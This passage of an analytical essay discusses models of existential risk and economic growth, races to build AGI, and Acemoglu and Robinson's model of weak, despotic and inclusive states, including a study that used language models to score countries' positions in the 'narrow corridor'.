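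This reasoning holds only if everything that affects the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which that doesn't happen. The hazard is A(t) × (1 + t)^−2, where (1 + t)^−2 stands for policies and tools that improve with time, regardless of technology. If A grows like (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2). Cumulative risk is finite if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more. The table applies this to a hazard that starts at 0.1 per cent a year, with t in centuries.

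| k | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|
| 0 (technology stands still) | 90% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 1 or more | 0 |

In this case, zero growth is the safest choice, and faster growth can reduce a good chance of survival to none. The result depends on whether safety improves as technology advances or as time passes. Some kinds of safety probably do depend on time. Inspectors may need years to win the trust of the governments they inspect, and some research has to proceed one step at a time, regardless of funding. Proposals to slow AI development rely on this possibility.

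### Safety as a luxury

In the main model, society chooses how much safety to buy. Technology grows at a rate g and sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it, between 0 and 1, and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky products. The hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where α and β are elasticities. Since α is positive, new technology always adds danger if x stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α. This means that a society could become safer by holding its consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. If β were no larger than α, even that would not reduce the hazard, and people could escape catastrophe only by giving up consumption almost entirely.

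A planner chooses x to maximise people's expected wellbeing, giving less weight to later years. The result depends heavily on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they might lose is worth less, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises at the rate αg. Later, extra consumption matters less, the future is worth more, and x starts to fall. From then on, the planner balances the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more against the harm from the added danger. The benefit is proportional to C^(1 − γ), where C is consumption, and the harm is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future.

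If γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so the value of the future levels off. The benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, so the hazard must shrink too to keep the two sides equal. With γ at 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. The result is an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, on which danger rises and then falls as society grows richer. The economist Simon Kuznets proposed a curve of this shape for inequality, and later economists applied it to pollution.

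If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for cumulative risk to be finite. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption, and the hazard levels off above zero. So in this model survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. Such estimates usually come from how people save, work and take financial risks, which is weak evidence of how much a civilisation would give up to avoid extinction.

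### A simulated future

In their simulation, technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future at the same rate, with γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change. The hazard rises until about 2049 and then falls, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 per cent. They chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see, so these results aren't a forecast.

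A ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the leap skips only ten years of a hazard near 0.1 per cent.

After 2049 the hazard falls slowly. In the long run it falls by 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. By a rough calculation from the same parameters, it returns to today's level only around 2150, and the chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 14 per cent. Safety is also expensive. Two centuries after the sacrifices begin, people consume less than a tenth of what they could, though still four or five times as much as at the start.

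Safety may be much cheaper than this, at least at first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024) that spending $400 billion over a decade would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 per cent or less. Spending about 0.06 per cent of the world's consumption would therefore cut the risk by about 5 per cent, which implies that β is at least 87 at today's level of spending. If β stayed at 87, two centuries of sacrifices would take only about 7 per cent of possible consumption. But people would presumably buy the cheapest protection first, so β would fall as spending rose.

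In another version of the model, safety comes from redundant safeguards that fail independently, like Sandberg and Armstrong's backup copies. If γ is 1.5 and growth is 2 per cent a year, the hazard falls by 1 per cent a year in the long run, and the sacrifices grow more slowly.

Survival also requires technology to keep growing. If growth slows so that technology follows t^k instead of rising exponentially, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that survival is possible only if k is greater than (β + γ − 1)/((β − α)(γ − 1)), which is 5 with the simulation's values. (Their published formula has α − β where the derivation gives β − α.) Technology that follows t^5 grows by about 5 per cent a year in year 100 and 0.5 per cent in year 1,000, so growth may slow a great deal but must never stop. At a steady 2 per cent, technology would be about 10^86 times more productive after 10,000 years, which is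 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If growth has a physical limit, the chance of lasting forever is zero in this model too, although civilisation might last a very long time.

### Dangerous discoveries

So far the model includes only what Gan calls state risk, which builds up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the risk that comes from making new discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn. They call this *transition risk*, and Gan calls it step risk.

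In the model, this hazard is proportional to the speed of discovery raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the time, so the total risk doesn't change. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles. If ζ is below 1, speeding up reduces the total. If all the danger is of this kind, stopping altogether is safest.

Policy strengthens the case for speed. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration reduces risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This is partly because one sacrifice can cover several experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases protects people from accidents in every laboratory, though each laboratory still needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overemphasises such shared protection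 and say that the effect of speed on transition risk remains ambiguous.

Both kinds of risk probably exist. If so, the safest speed is between stopping and racing. Suppose state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, discovery at today's speed adds 0.4 per cent, and ζ is 2. The table shows the chance of surviving the amount of progress that would take 100 years at today's speed.

| Speed of progress | Years taken | Chance of survival |
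|---|---|---|
| Double | 50 | 43% |
| Today's | 100 | 61% |
| Half | 200 | 67% |
| A quarter | 400 | 61% |

According to the abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 revision, the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and below that rate, faster growth raises consumption without adding to cumulative risk. This doesn't imply that today's rate is too low. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, draws the much stronger lesson that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." The table is a counterexample to this lesson, since halving the speed makes survival more likely even though state risk is present throughout.

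### Jones's gamble

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and a planner decides how long to use it. The planner should stop when people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. An average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption.

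With γ at 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer. The planner uses the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, the planner stops using it after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never uses the AI, even with γ at 1.

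In his second model, society chooses at the outset whether to keep growing at 2 per cent a year or to adopt AI and face a one-time risk that everyone dies. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

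If γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption justifies little risk. Longer lives justify far more, because they offset the risk of death directly. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, a planner who discounts the future much less accepts a risk of 3.1 per cent instead of 7.1. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would live longer.

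So in both papers a high γ favours safety: Jones's planner refuses most gambles, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends enough on safety for civilisation to survive. Their advice about speed differs because Jones leaves out existing dangers. In Jones's model, a society that refuses the gamble faces no risk of extinction, so by waiting it gives up only consumption and longer lives. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people would consider extinction much worse.

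The 2023 models also leave out spending on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) adds it. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the paper's scenarios, at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

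Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. One per cent of world consumption would be about 7,000 times as much. They think the estimate is much too low because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of work on smaller disasters that also helps against large ones. But even if actual spending were a hundred times the estimate, the gap would still be wide.

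### Does the danger pass?

The risk Kuznets curve gives a reason to believe in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a dangerous period that civilisation either fails to survive or leaves for good. The safe period afterwards would be a middle outcome, so the argument for it is directly relevant to convergence.

The mathematical form of the hazard is the weakest part of that argument. Aschenbrenner's earlier draft (2020) made the hazard depend on the amounts of consumption and safety goods, each with a constant elasticity. If consumption's elasticity was much larger than safety's, catastrophe could be inevitable. But the elasticities might not stay constant. If safety measures are weak today but become strong later, someone who measured both elasticities perfectly today would wrongly conclude that civilisation was doomed. It is just as possible to conclude wrongly that civilisation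 is safe, because safety measures that work well today could become less effective.

Nobody can measure these parameters perfectly, because that would require a record of how the chance of extinction has changed over time. The newer version has the same weakness. Changing α from 1 to 2 in the simulation reduces the chance of surviving forever from 65 per cent to zero, and no historical evidence rules out the higher value. As people get richer, they have reason to give up a larger share of their consumption for safety. This more modest conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula, but it leaves open whether the larger share would be enough.

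The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. He objected to the earlier draft because it blamed danger on consumption. That is reasonable for climate change, but people who expect a catastrophe from engineered diseases or AI usually blame the technology itself. In the 2024 version the hazard depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. It does answer the objection as he stated it, but the new version still assumes that society can always buy enough safety by consuming less, and it's unclear how much that would help once the recipe for a plague is public.

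Thorstad also shows that the value of reducing risk today depends heavily on how safe later centuries are. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, a high risk in later centuries works like a high discount rate, because it makes the future less likely to happen. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds an average of five years to civilisation's future. If the risk is 2 per cent, the same cut adds 50 years. People who think the present is very dangerous therefore can't claim that reducing today's risk secures an enormous future, unless they expect the danger to end soon.

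Sagan thought that humanity was in danger because it had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". The hope that wisdom will catch up is open to Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted the time of perils rather than argued for it. Wisdom would also have to outpace the danger from new powers, contrary to the two-rate argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has the advantage that people only need to become richer, with the same tastes, and don't need to become wiser.

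### One planner for the whole world

The model assumes that the coordination problem is already solved, because a single planner acts on those tastes for everyone. The planner weighs all the world's gains against all its losses and chooses one x for the entire planet. Such a planner would never build a nuclear weapon, since there would be nobody to deter.

Suppose the simulation's planner is replaced by ten equal countries, each causing a tenth of the danger and counting only the harm to its own people. In a rough calculation with the other parameters unchanged, safety spending starts around 2130 instead of 2049, the hazard peaks at about 0.9 per cent a year instead of 0.18, and the chance of surviving forever falls from 65 per cent to about 10. Some chance remains because each country still wants more safety as it gets richer.

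Countries might also disagree about how much risk to take. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, an average American would accept the AI at a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7 per cent. Someone who consumes half as much would accept up to 4 per cent, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8 per cent. Everyone faces the same risk, so if a poor country took a risk that was reasonable for its own people, it could also kill people in a rich country that had refused that risk.

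Even individual governments don't behave like the planner. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without special concern for distant generations, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

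Assuming a planner also hides the risk of domination. An authority that could hold the whole world's consumption below a tenth of what was possible, for centuries, would need something like the powers of Bostrom's surveillance state. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define existential catastrophe broadly enough to include permanent tyranny, but in their formula stricter policy always reduces the hazard, so the planner can never be its source.

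### Races without a planner

The ten countries in that calculation merely neglect one another, but rivals may also want to get ahead, which gives them another reason to skimp on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. In the model, when the same total is divided among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, which makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative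 expected value for them.

*Strategic preemption* may explain such behaviour. If a rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, holding back doesn't remove the danger. Suppose deployment by either side brings an expected loss of 20 to both, and the first to deploy gains 10. Going first is worth −10, and letting the rival go first is worth −20. If the expected loss doubles to 40, the figures are −30 and −40, and going first is still better by 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the cancellation effect, because the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. A larger shared loss only widens the range of conditions in which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss, without deterring anyone.

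In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a high enough hazard does stop the race. Holding back can achieve something there because firms see and respond to each other's progress, so one firm's restraint can keep the other restrained. But two tied firms both pause if they start slightly above the safety threshold and race if they start far above it. The same firms might therefore correct a small overshoot but make a large one worse.

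The size of the prize also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Its model gives a country a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, and one racing alone has an 82 per cent chance of winning. Suppose also that each country that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

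| What a country does | W = 0.5 | W = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and the rival pauses | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Races, and the rival pauses | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Pauses, and the rival races | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Races, and the rival races | 0.60 | 0.72 |

When W is 0.5, each country does better by racing, regardless of what the other does, so both race and end up with 0.60 instead of 0.75. When W is 0.2, each does better by pausing regardless, so no treaty is needed. The disaster is equally likely in both cases. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a race less likely by reducing W, if both sides believed that the winner would honor the agreement.

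Growing wealth may help too. In the first model in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026, draft), competitors eventually grow rich enough that they stop racing, provided that racing makes them richer. Part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result therefore holds without a planner. But the outcome is often still worse than the one a planner would choose, and a disaster could happen before anyone is rich enough to stop.

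Other remedies for racing concentrate power. In Currie's second model, a team with a large enough lead can be as careful as a planner would be and still win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can sometimes make people better off. Either remedy would reduce the danger of a careless race but leave fewer rivals able to check the winner. A model that includes only the risk of disaster would omit that drawback.

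## A model of state and society with three stable outcomes

Rivals can check a winner only if they are strong enough, and they need a reason to stay strong. In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2017) study this problem inside a single country, as a contest between rulers and citizens. They show that the contest can settle in three ways: rulers dominate (a *despotic* state), citizens keep the state from developing (a *weak* state), or both sides become powerful and stay evenly matched (an *inclusive* state). The inclusive state lies between the other two and is also an attractor, even though both sides are trying to win.

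The model's two quantities, state power and society's power, don't correspond neatly to capability and coordination capacity. State power covers soldiers, officials and the ability to tax and regulate, so it combines capability with much coordination. Society's power is citizens' ability to organise and act together, which is a form of coordination, but in the model it matters mainly as a way to resist the rulers. Among the model's outcomes, the despotic state is close to domination. The weak state differs from chaos because clans and customs can keep some order without a government, and a state may develop later.

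### The contest

An elite controls the state, and everyone else makes up society. State power, s, and society's power, x, both lie between 0 and 1. Each side chooses how much to invest in its power, which otherwise decays at a rate δ. The two sides then compete for the country's output, which is fixed at 1 in the simplest version. The elite wins if s is at least as large as x plus a random amount that represents luck. The sides may fight or divide the output according to their chances of winning.

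Each side invests until the last unit of power costs as much as it brings in. The powers of society and the state therefore change at these rates:

ẋ = max{(c′ₓ)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{γₓ − x, 0}), 0} − δ

ṡ = max{(c′ₛ)⁻¹(h(s − x) − max{γₛ − s, 0}), 0} − δ

Here h is the gain from a little extra power, and c′ is the marginal cost, or the cost of the last unit invested. The expression (c′)⁻¹ gives the investment at which the marginal cost equals the gain. Below the threshold γ, power costs more to build.

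The gain h is largest when the two sides are evenly matched. Extra power makes a difference only if the contest would otherwise have been very close, and close contests are most common between equals. An extra battalion might decide a war between two similar armies, but it would rarely matter in a war between an empire and a village, whichever side had it. A wide gap therefore discourages both sides, because the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little need to try harder. The growth of each side's power thus depends on how strong the other is, which is a form of coupling.

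The threshold reflects the cost of building power from almost nothing. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022), the published version of the theory, gives the example of Britain's excise tax. The government had to train, pay and supervise officers all over the country before the system worked, but expanding it afterwards was cheaper. Citizens who want to organise nationally face similar costs. If a side's power falls below the threshold, investment becomes more expensive, so that side invests less and its power falls further.

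### A worked example

Suppose h(z) = 1 − |z|, so the gain is 1 when the sides are equal and shrinks as the gap widens. Each side has a depreciation rate of 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 and a marginal cost of 0.3 + i, where i is its investment. The power of a side above the threshold then changes at a rate of 0.6 minus the gap. For a side below the threshold, the rate is 0.6 minus both the gap and its shortfall. Power never falls faster than 0.1 per unit of time, because investment can't be negative.

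| Society at the start | State at the start | Society at the end | State at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Inclusive |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | Despotic |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | Weak |

In the first row the gap is 0.5, so the state and society each grow by 0.1 per unit of time. After two units the state reaches its maximum of 1, with society at 0.5. Society then catches up, growing faster as the gap closes.

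In the second row the gap is 0.6, and the state invests just enough to replace what it loses. Society is below the threshold, so it invests nothing and its power falls to zero after two units of time. The state then has no rival and lets its power decline to 0.6.

The state therefore ends up stronger when it faces a strong society. But the elite has no reason to welcome this, because it wins only half of contests in the inclusive state, compared with 92 per cent in the despotic one. With output fixed, the inclusive state is also wasteful, because the two sides together devote twice as much to maintaining their power and produce nothing extra. Acemoglu and Robinson later let output rise with both kinds of power, and the same three outcomes remain.

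When the state starts at 0.8, the boundary between the two basins lies where society's power is about 0.26. A society at 0.2 could avoid the despotic outcome with an extra 0.07. Once its power has fallen to zero and the state has settled at 0.6, it would need about 0.19. Escape gets harder with time, but a large enough uprising could still succeed, so the despotic outcome is an attractor rather than an absorbing state.

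The example departs from two of the paper's technical assumptions. The paper requires h to be smooth, while 1 − |z| has a kink at zero. It also rules out equal marginal costs at the level of investment that just offsets decay. With the example's equal costs, two sides that are both above the threshold and exactly 0.6 apart would stay where they are, though the smallest push would set them moving. The simulation in the 2022 paper also gives both sides identical costs. Neither difference affects the three results in the table.

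### What the middle outcome needs

Raising society's marginal cost from 0.3 + i to 1 + i, with everything else unchanged, makes domination the only outcome. Extra power is never worth more than 1, so society never invests. Its power falls to zero from every starting point, and the state's power settles at 0.6.

The original theory excludes this case by assuming that evenly matched sides gain enough from extra power to cover its upkeep. A smaller increase in the cost, to 0.4 + i, is enough to make a society that starts at 0.3 lose to a state that starts at 0.8. As the cost rises further, the basin of the inclusive state shrinks until it disappears at 0.9 + i.

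In real life, rulers try to make it harder for society to build up its power by banning meetings, arresting organisers and reading private messages. In the model, rulers can only build up their own power, and doing so makes it no harder for society to build up its own. This omission makes the middle outcome look safer than it is.

The outcome also depends on the maximum of 1, because in the first row of the table society closes the gap only after the state has stopped growing. If society's marginal cost is slightly higher than the state's, at 0.31 + i, society still reaches 1 with the maximum in place. Without the maximum, the gap grows by 0.01 per unit of time, even if the two sides start as equals. Both become much more powerful for a long time, but once the gap reaches 0.59, society can no longer replace the power it loses, and its power eventually falls to zero.

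A maximum is reasonable for some kinds of state power, since no government can collect more than the whole of a country's income in tax. It is much harder to defend for technological capability, which, according to the argument for convergence, should keep growing. The result also depends on measuring the gap as a difference. If the chance of winning depended on the ratio of the two powers, a gap of 0.59 would matter less as both sides grew more powerful.

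### Patient rulers and citizens

So far, each side has cared only about the next contest. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider sides that look further ahead, and they prove that if both are patient enough, only the inclusive state remains stable and every starting point leads to it.

The reason is that a defeated side can recover. Citizens with no power can invest heavily until they pass the threshold, then compete as equals. The heavy investment is temporary and the benefit lasts, so citizens who are patient enough will make it. The same reasoning applies to an elite in a weak state.

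This result is the opposite of convergence to chaos or domination, but it doesn't fit history well. The 2017 paper describes the Mani, a peninsula in southern Greece, where clans kept out central government under Roman, Byzantine, Venetian and Ottoman rule. Despotic states have also lasted for centuries. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore need to assume impatient players to explain the cases that interest them. In the 2022 paper, they defend this assumption by pointing out that elite families may die out, fall in battle or lose their state to a conqueror.

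Such things happen, but the simulation in the 2017 paper requires far more impatience than they suggest. All three outcomes exist only when the discount rate is above 60 per unit of time. In the model, people discount the future only because a new generation may replace them, so a rate of 60 means a generation lasts a sixtieth of a unit on average. Neglected power falls by 0.1 per unit, so it would take 10 units, or 600 generations, to fall from 1 to 0. That is 15,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Acemoglu and Robinson didn't fit these numbers to any country, and other values might require less impatience. But repression seems a better explanation than impatience for why subjects of a despotic state so often fail to organise.

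### The same war, three results

Political scientists have often argued that war builds strong states, because governments need taxes and officials to wage it. In this model, the effect depends on where a country starts. Suppose a foreign threat adds 0.2 to state power in three countries.

| Society and state before | Heading for | Society and state after | Heading for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | Weak | 0.8 and 0.2 | Weak |
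| 0.8 and 0.2 | Weak | 0.8 and 0.4 | Inclusive |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | Inclusive | 0.3 and 1 | Despotic |

The threat has no lasting effect on the first country, but it pushes the second into the basin of the inclusive state and pushes the third out of it.

Acemoglu and Robinson see these three patterns in Montenegro, Switzerland and Prussia. Montenegro's clans fought the Ottomans for centuries without accepting a central government. Several clans revolted when Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a member of one of those clans assassinated him in 1860.

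In 1291, three Swiss cantons swore to defend one another and settle their disputes peacefully. The threat from the Habsburgs, whose army they defeated in 1315, gave these otherwise independent communities a reason to accept common decisions. The cantons already had assemblies that could hold leaders to account.

The Thirty Years War had devastated Prussia, and its ruler, Frederick William, wanted a better army. In 1653 he persuaded a representative assembly to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years and let his own officials collect the money. Once those officials were in place, he began to tax without the assemblies' consent.

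The comparison suggests that inclusive states become stronger, but the evidence is thin. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that taxes took about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland in 1860, compared with 5 per cent in Prussia. The Swiss federal government collected only 1.8 per cent. They had no figures for cantonal taxes, so they inferred the rest partly from the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018.

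The 2017 paper also compares ancient Athens with Sparta. Athenian reformers banned enslavement for debt, opened offices to more citizens and let voters exile a powerful person for ten years. The state gained courts, taxes and public works over the same period. Athens fell under tyrants after the first of these reforms, and domestic opponents overthrew its democracy twice during the Peloponnesian War. Athens recovered each time, as the model predicts for a country near an attractor. But Macedon suppressed the democracy in 322 BC after defeating Athens in war. The model leaves out foreign conquest, so two societies may still destroy each other even if state and society are well balanced within each.

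A theory in which small initial differences have large effects is also difficult to test, because a historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find one. The 2022 paper offers better tests. For example, if two countries have equally strong societies and suffer the same shock in favour of the state, the one with the stronger state should be more likely to become despotic. To check this, researchers would have to measure the power of both state and society before knowing the outcome.

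### The narrow corridor and its critics

Acemoglu and Robinson brought these ideas to a wider audience in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. The corridor is the region where state and society are balanced closely enough for liberty to grow. In a review of the book, Surdea Hernea (2022) points out that its idea of liberty includes the ability to act on one's choices as well as freedom from fear and dominance. A weak state doesn't provide this kind of liberty. In what the book calls the "cage of norms", a society without a state prevents violence through restrictive social customs (MIT News). The book calls the joint growth of state and society the "Red Queen effect", after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

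The corridor widens as state and society both become stronger. The 2017 paper gives one possible reason. If the extra disadvantage of being weak depends on how far a side is behind its rival, the corridor exists when both sides are stronger but disappears when both are very weak, and even a small advantage then grows until one side has no power left. A balanced increase in power can therefore make a safe balance easier to keep, whereas in the two-rate argument growing power makes it harder.

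Several scholars object to treating "state" and "society" as two players. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, praises the book's scope but argues that it should examine interactions within each category and address counterexamples. Wang, in *State-in-Society 2.0*, argues that the boundary between state and society is often blurred, because local notables may collect taxes or keep order for the government while representing their neighbours.

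The model treats society as a single player, so it assumes that citizens have already solved the problem of acting together, which is an especially serious objection to a theory about coordination. Someone who joins a dangerous protest bears the risk personally, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose the citizens in the worked example count only half of each gain, because the rest goes to people who stayed at home. The society that started at 0.3 against a state at 0.8 now stops investing and loses. If they count less than 40 per cent, the inclusive state is no longer a stable outcome.

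Wang also thinks the book gives too much weight to initial conditions. It presents China as a country where the state has dominated society without interruption since the Qin dynasty, which leaves little room for the turning points that interest historians. McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, calls their account "mechanical, materialist, and structuralist" and says it neglects ideas. McCloskey adds that they confuse necessary conditions with sufficient ones. A balance of power might be necessary for liberty but not sufficient.

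According to Wang's summary, the book says that Weimar Germany left the corridor because state and society each tried to destroy the other, with landowners particularly afraid of losing their estates. But in the simplest version of the model, the two sides compete for a fixed prize that the winner takes entirely, and this competition keeps an evenly matched country in the middle. The book therefore needs a further explanation of why some contests strengthen both sides and others wreck the institutions they take place in. Deudney's mutual restraint, which also relies on balanced power, would need one too.

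### Artificial general intelligence and the corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence could push countries out of the corridor on either side. Governments could use it for surveillance and control, which leads towards despotism. If it spread quickly to companies and other groups, they might become so capable that the state loses its authority.

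Bullock and colleagues describe three channels for these changes:

- **Individual decisions.** Officials now use their own judgement when they apply rules to particular people. Machines could take over those decisions.
- **Organisations.** Agencies made up of many officials could become integrated computer systems, with fewer people in a position to object.
- **Democracy.** AI could change how citizens tell governments what they want and how governments respond.

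They recommend technical safeguards, human oversight within automated agencies, and rules that can adapt as the technology changes. They also suggest privacy-enhancing technology and new ways for citizens to take part in government.

The worked example suggests that these fears would be justified if AI helped one side much more than the other, but that a lower cost of power does not by itself threaten the middle outcome. Suppose that AI cuts the marginal cost of power from 0.3 + i to 0.1 + i for both sides. A society that starts at 0.2 against a state at 0.8 would previously have lost everything, but now it reaches the inclusive state. If only the state's cost falls, even a society that starts at 0.3 ends in domination. If only society's cost falls, a country with society at 0.8 and the state at 0.3 ends up with a weak state instead of an inclusive one.

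Access to AI doesn't automatically make a government stronger, either. Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department whose fraud-detection model correctly identified fake companies, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently on the results because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

The second danger fits the model less well because the model has only two players, so any power that the state lacks must belong to society. A company with its own advanced AI might weaken the government without giving citizens any more control. If the company eventually replaced the government, the country would have gone from a weak state to domination by a new ruler. In the model, this would appear as a gain for society followed by a loss.

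### Asking language models to map twelve countries

The book describes national histories as paths through the corridor but doesn't plot them. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, published in July, Songhori (2026) tried to plot these paths for twelve countries using four AI models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

For each country and decade, a model first listed events and trends that had affected the power of the state or society. It then scored the power of each from 0 to 10, using written definitions and its own scores for earlier decades. This took about 1,600 model calls and cost roughly $15.

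Most results matched the book's categories. The models placed Britain, France, the United States and India inside the corridor by 2020. They rated the state as much stronger than society in China and Iran, and as weak in Somalia, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Colombia ended at the lower edge of the corridor. Chile left it after the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. The one clear surprise was Zambia, which the models put inside the corridor because of its multiparty elections and peaceful transfers of power. Songhori had expected a state that existed mostly on paper.

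Songhori compared the scores with V-Dem, a database of expert judgements about political systems. On the level of society's power, the two often agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for China and 0.87 for France, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed less well on changes from one decade to the next. For changes in state power, most correlations were weak and several were negative, partly because the V-Dem measure covers control of territory, which hardly changes in an established state.

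The larger problem is that the models had probably been trained on both the V-Dem data and the book. Songhori acknowledges the overlap with V-Dem and therefore treats agreement with it as consistency with expert opinion, not proof of accuracy. An example in the appendix shows how the book can affect a score. The instructions name the book, and the list of events that Anthropic's model produced for Britain from 1829 to 1838 included a remark that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as an example of movement within the corridor. That remark then became part of the instructions for scoring the decade. The model gave society 7.5 and the state 8, and explained the scores as "balanced growth within the corridor".

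Agreement between the four models doesn't solve this, since they may all have been trained on the same books. Songhori also translated the instructions for five countries into local languages and found that the paths moved only slightly, but the models often still reasoned in English.

For India, even the comparison with the book is uncertain. Songhori says the book places India inside the corridor, while Wang reads it as placing India near the opposite extreme from China, with a state too weak to overcome the restrictions of caste. The four models barely agreed on how India's state power had changed over time, scoring 0.16 on the scale Songhori uses, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

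The paper also makes historical mistakes. It says that Congolese state power rose under Mobutu and then collapsed around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not seize power until 1965.

A better test would hide the names of the countries and the theory or, as Songhori suggests for future work, ask about invented histories that no model could have read. Even accurate positions would not show whether the corridor is an attractor, because that depends on how countries move after a disturbance. Chile's return could mean that the coup never pushed it out of the middle basin, or that a later shock pushed it back in. To distinguish between these, researchers would need to use data from other countries to estimate where the boundary lies, then check whether it predicts what happened in Chile.

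## Malthus, World3 and how their conclusions depended on assumed rates

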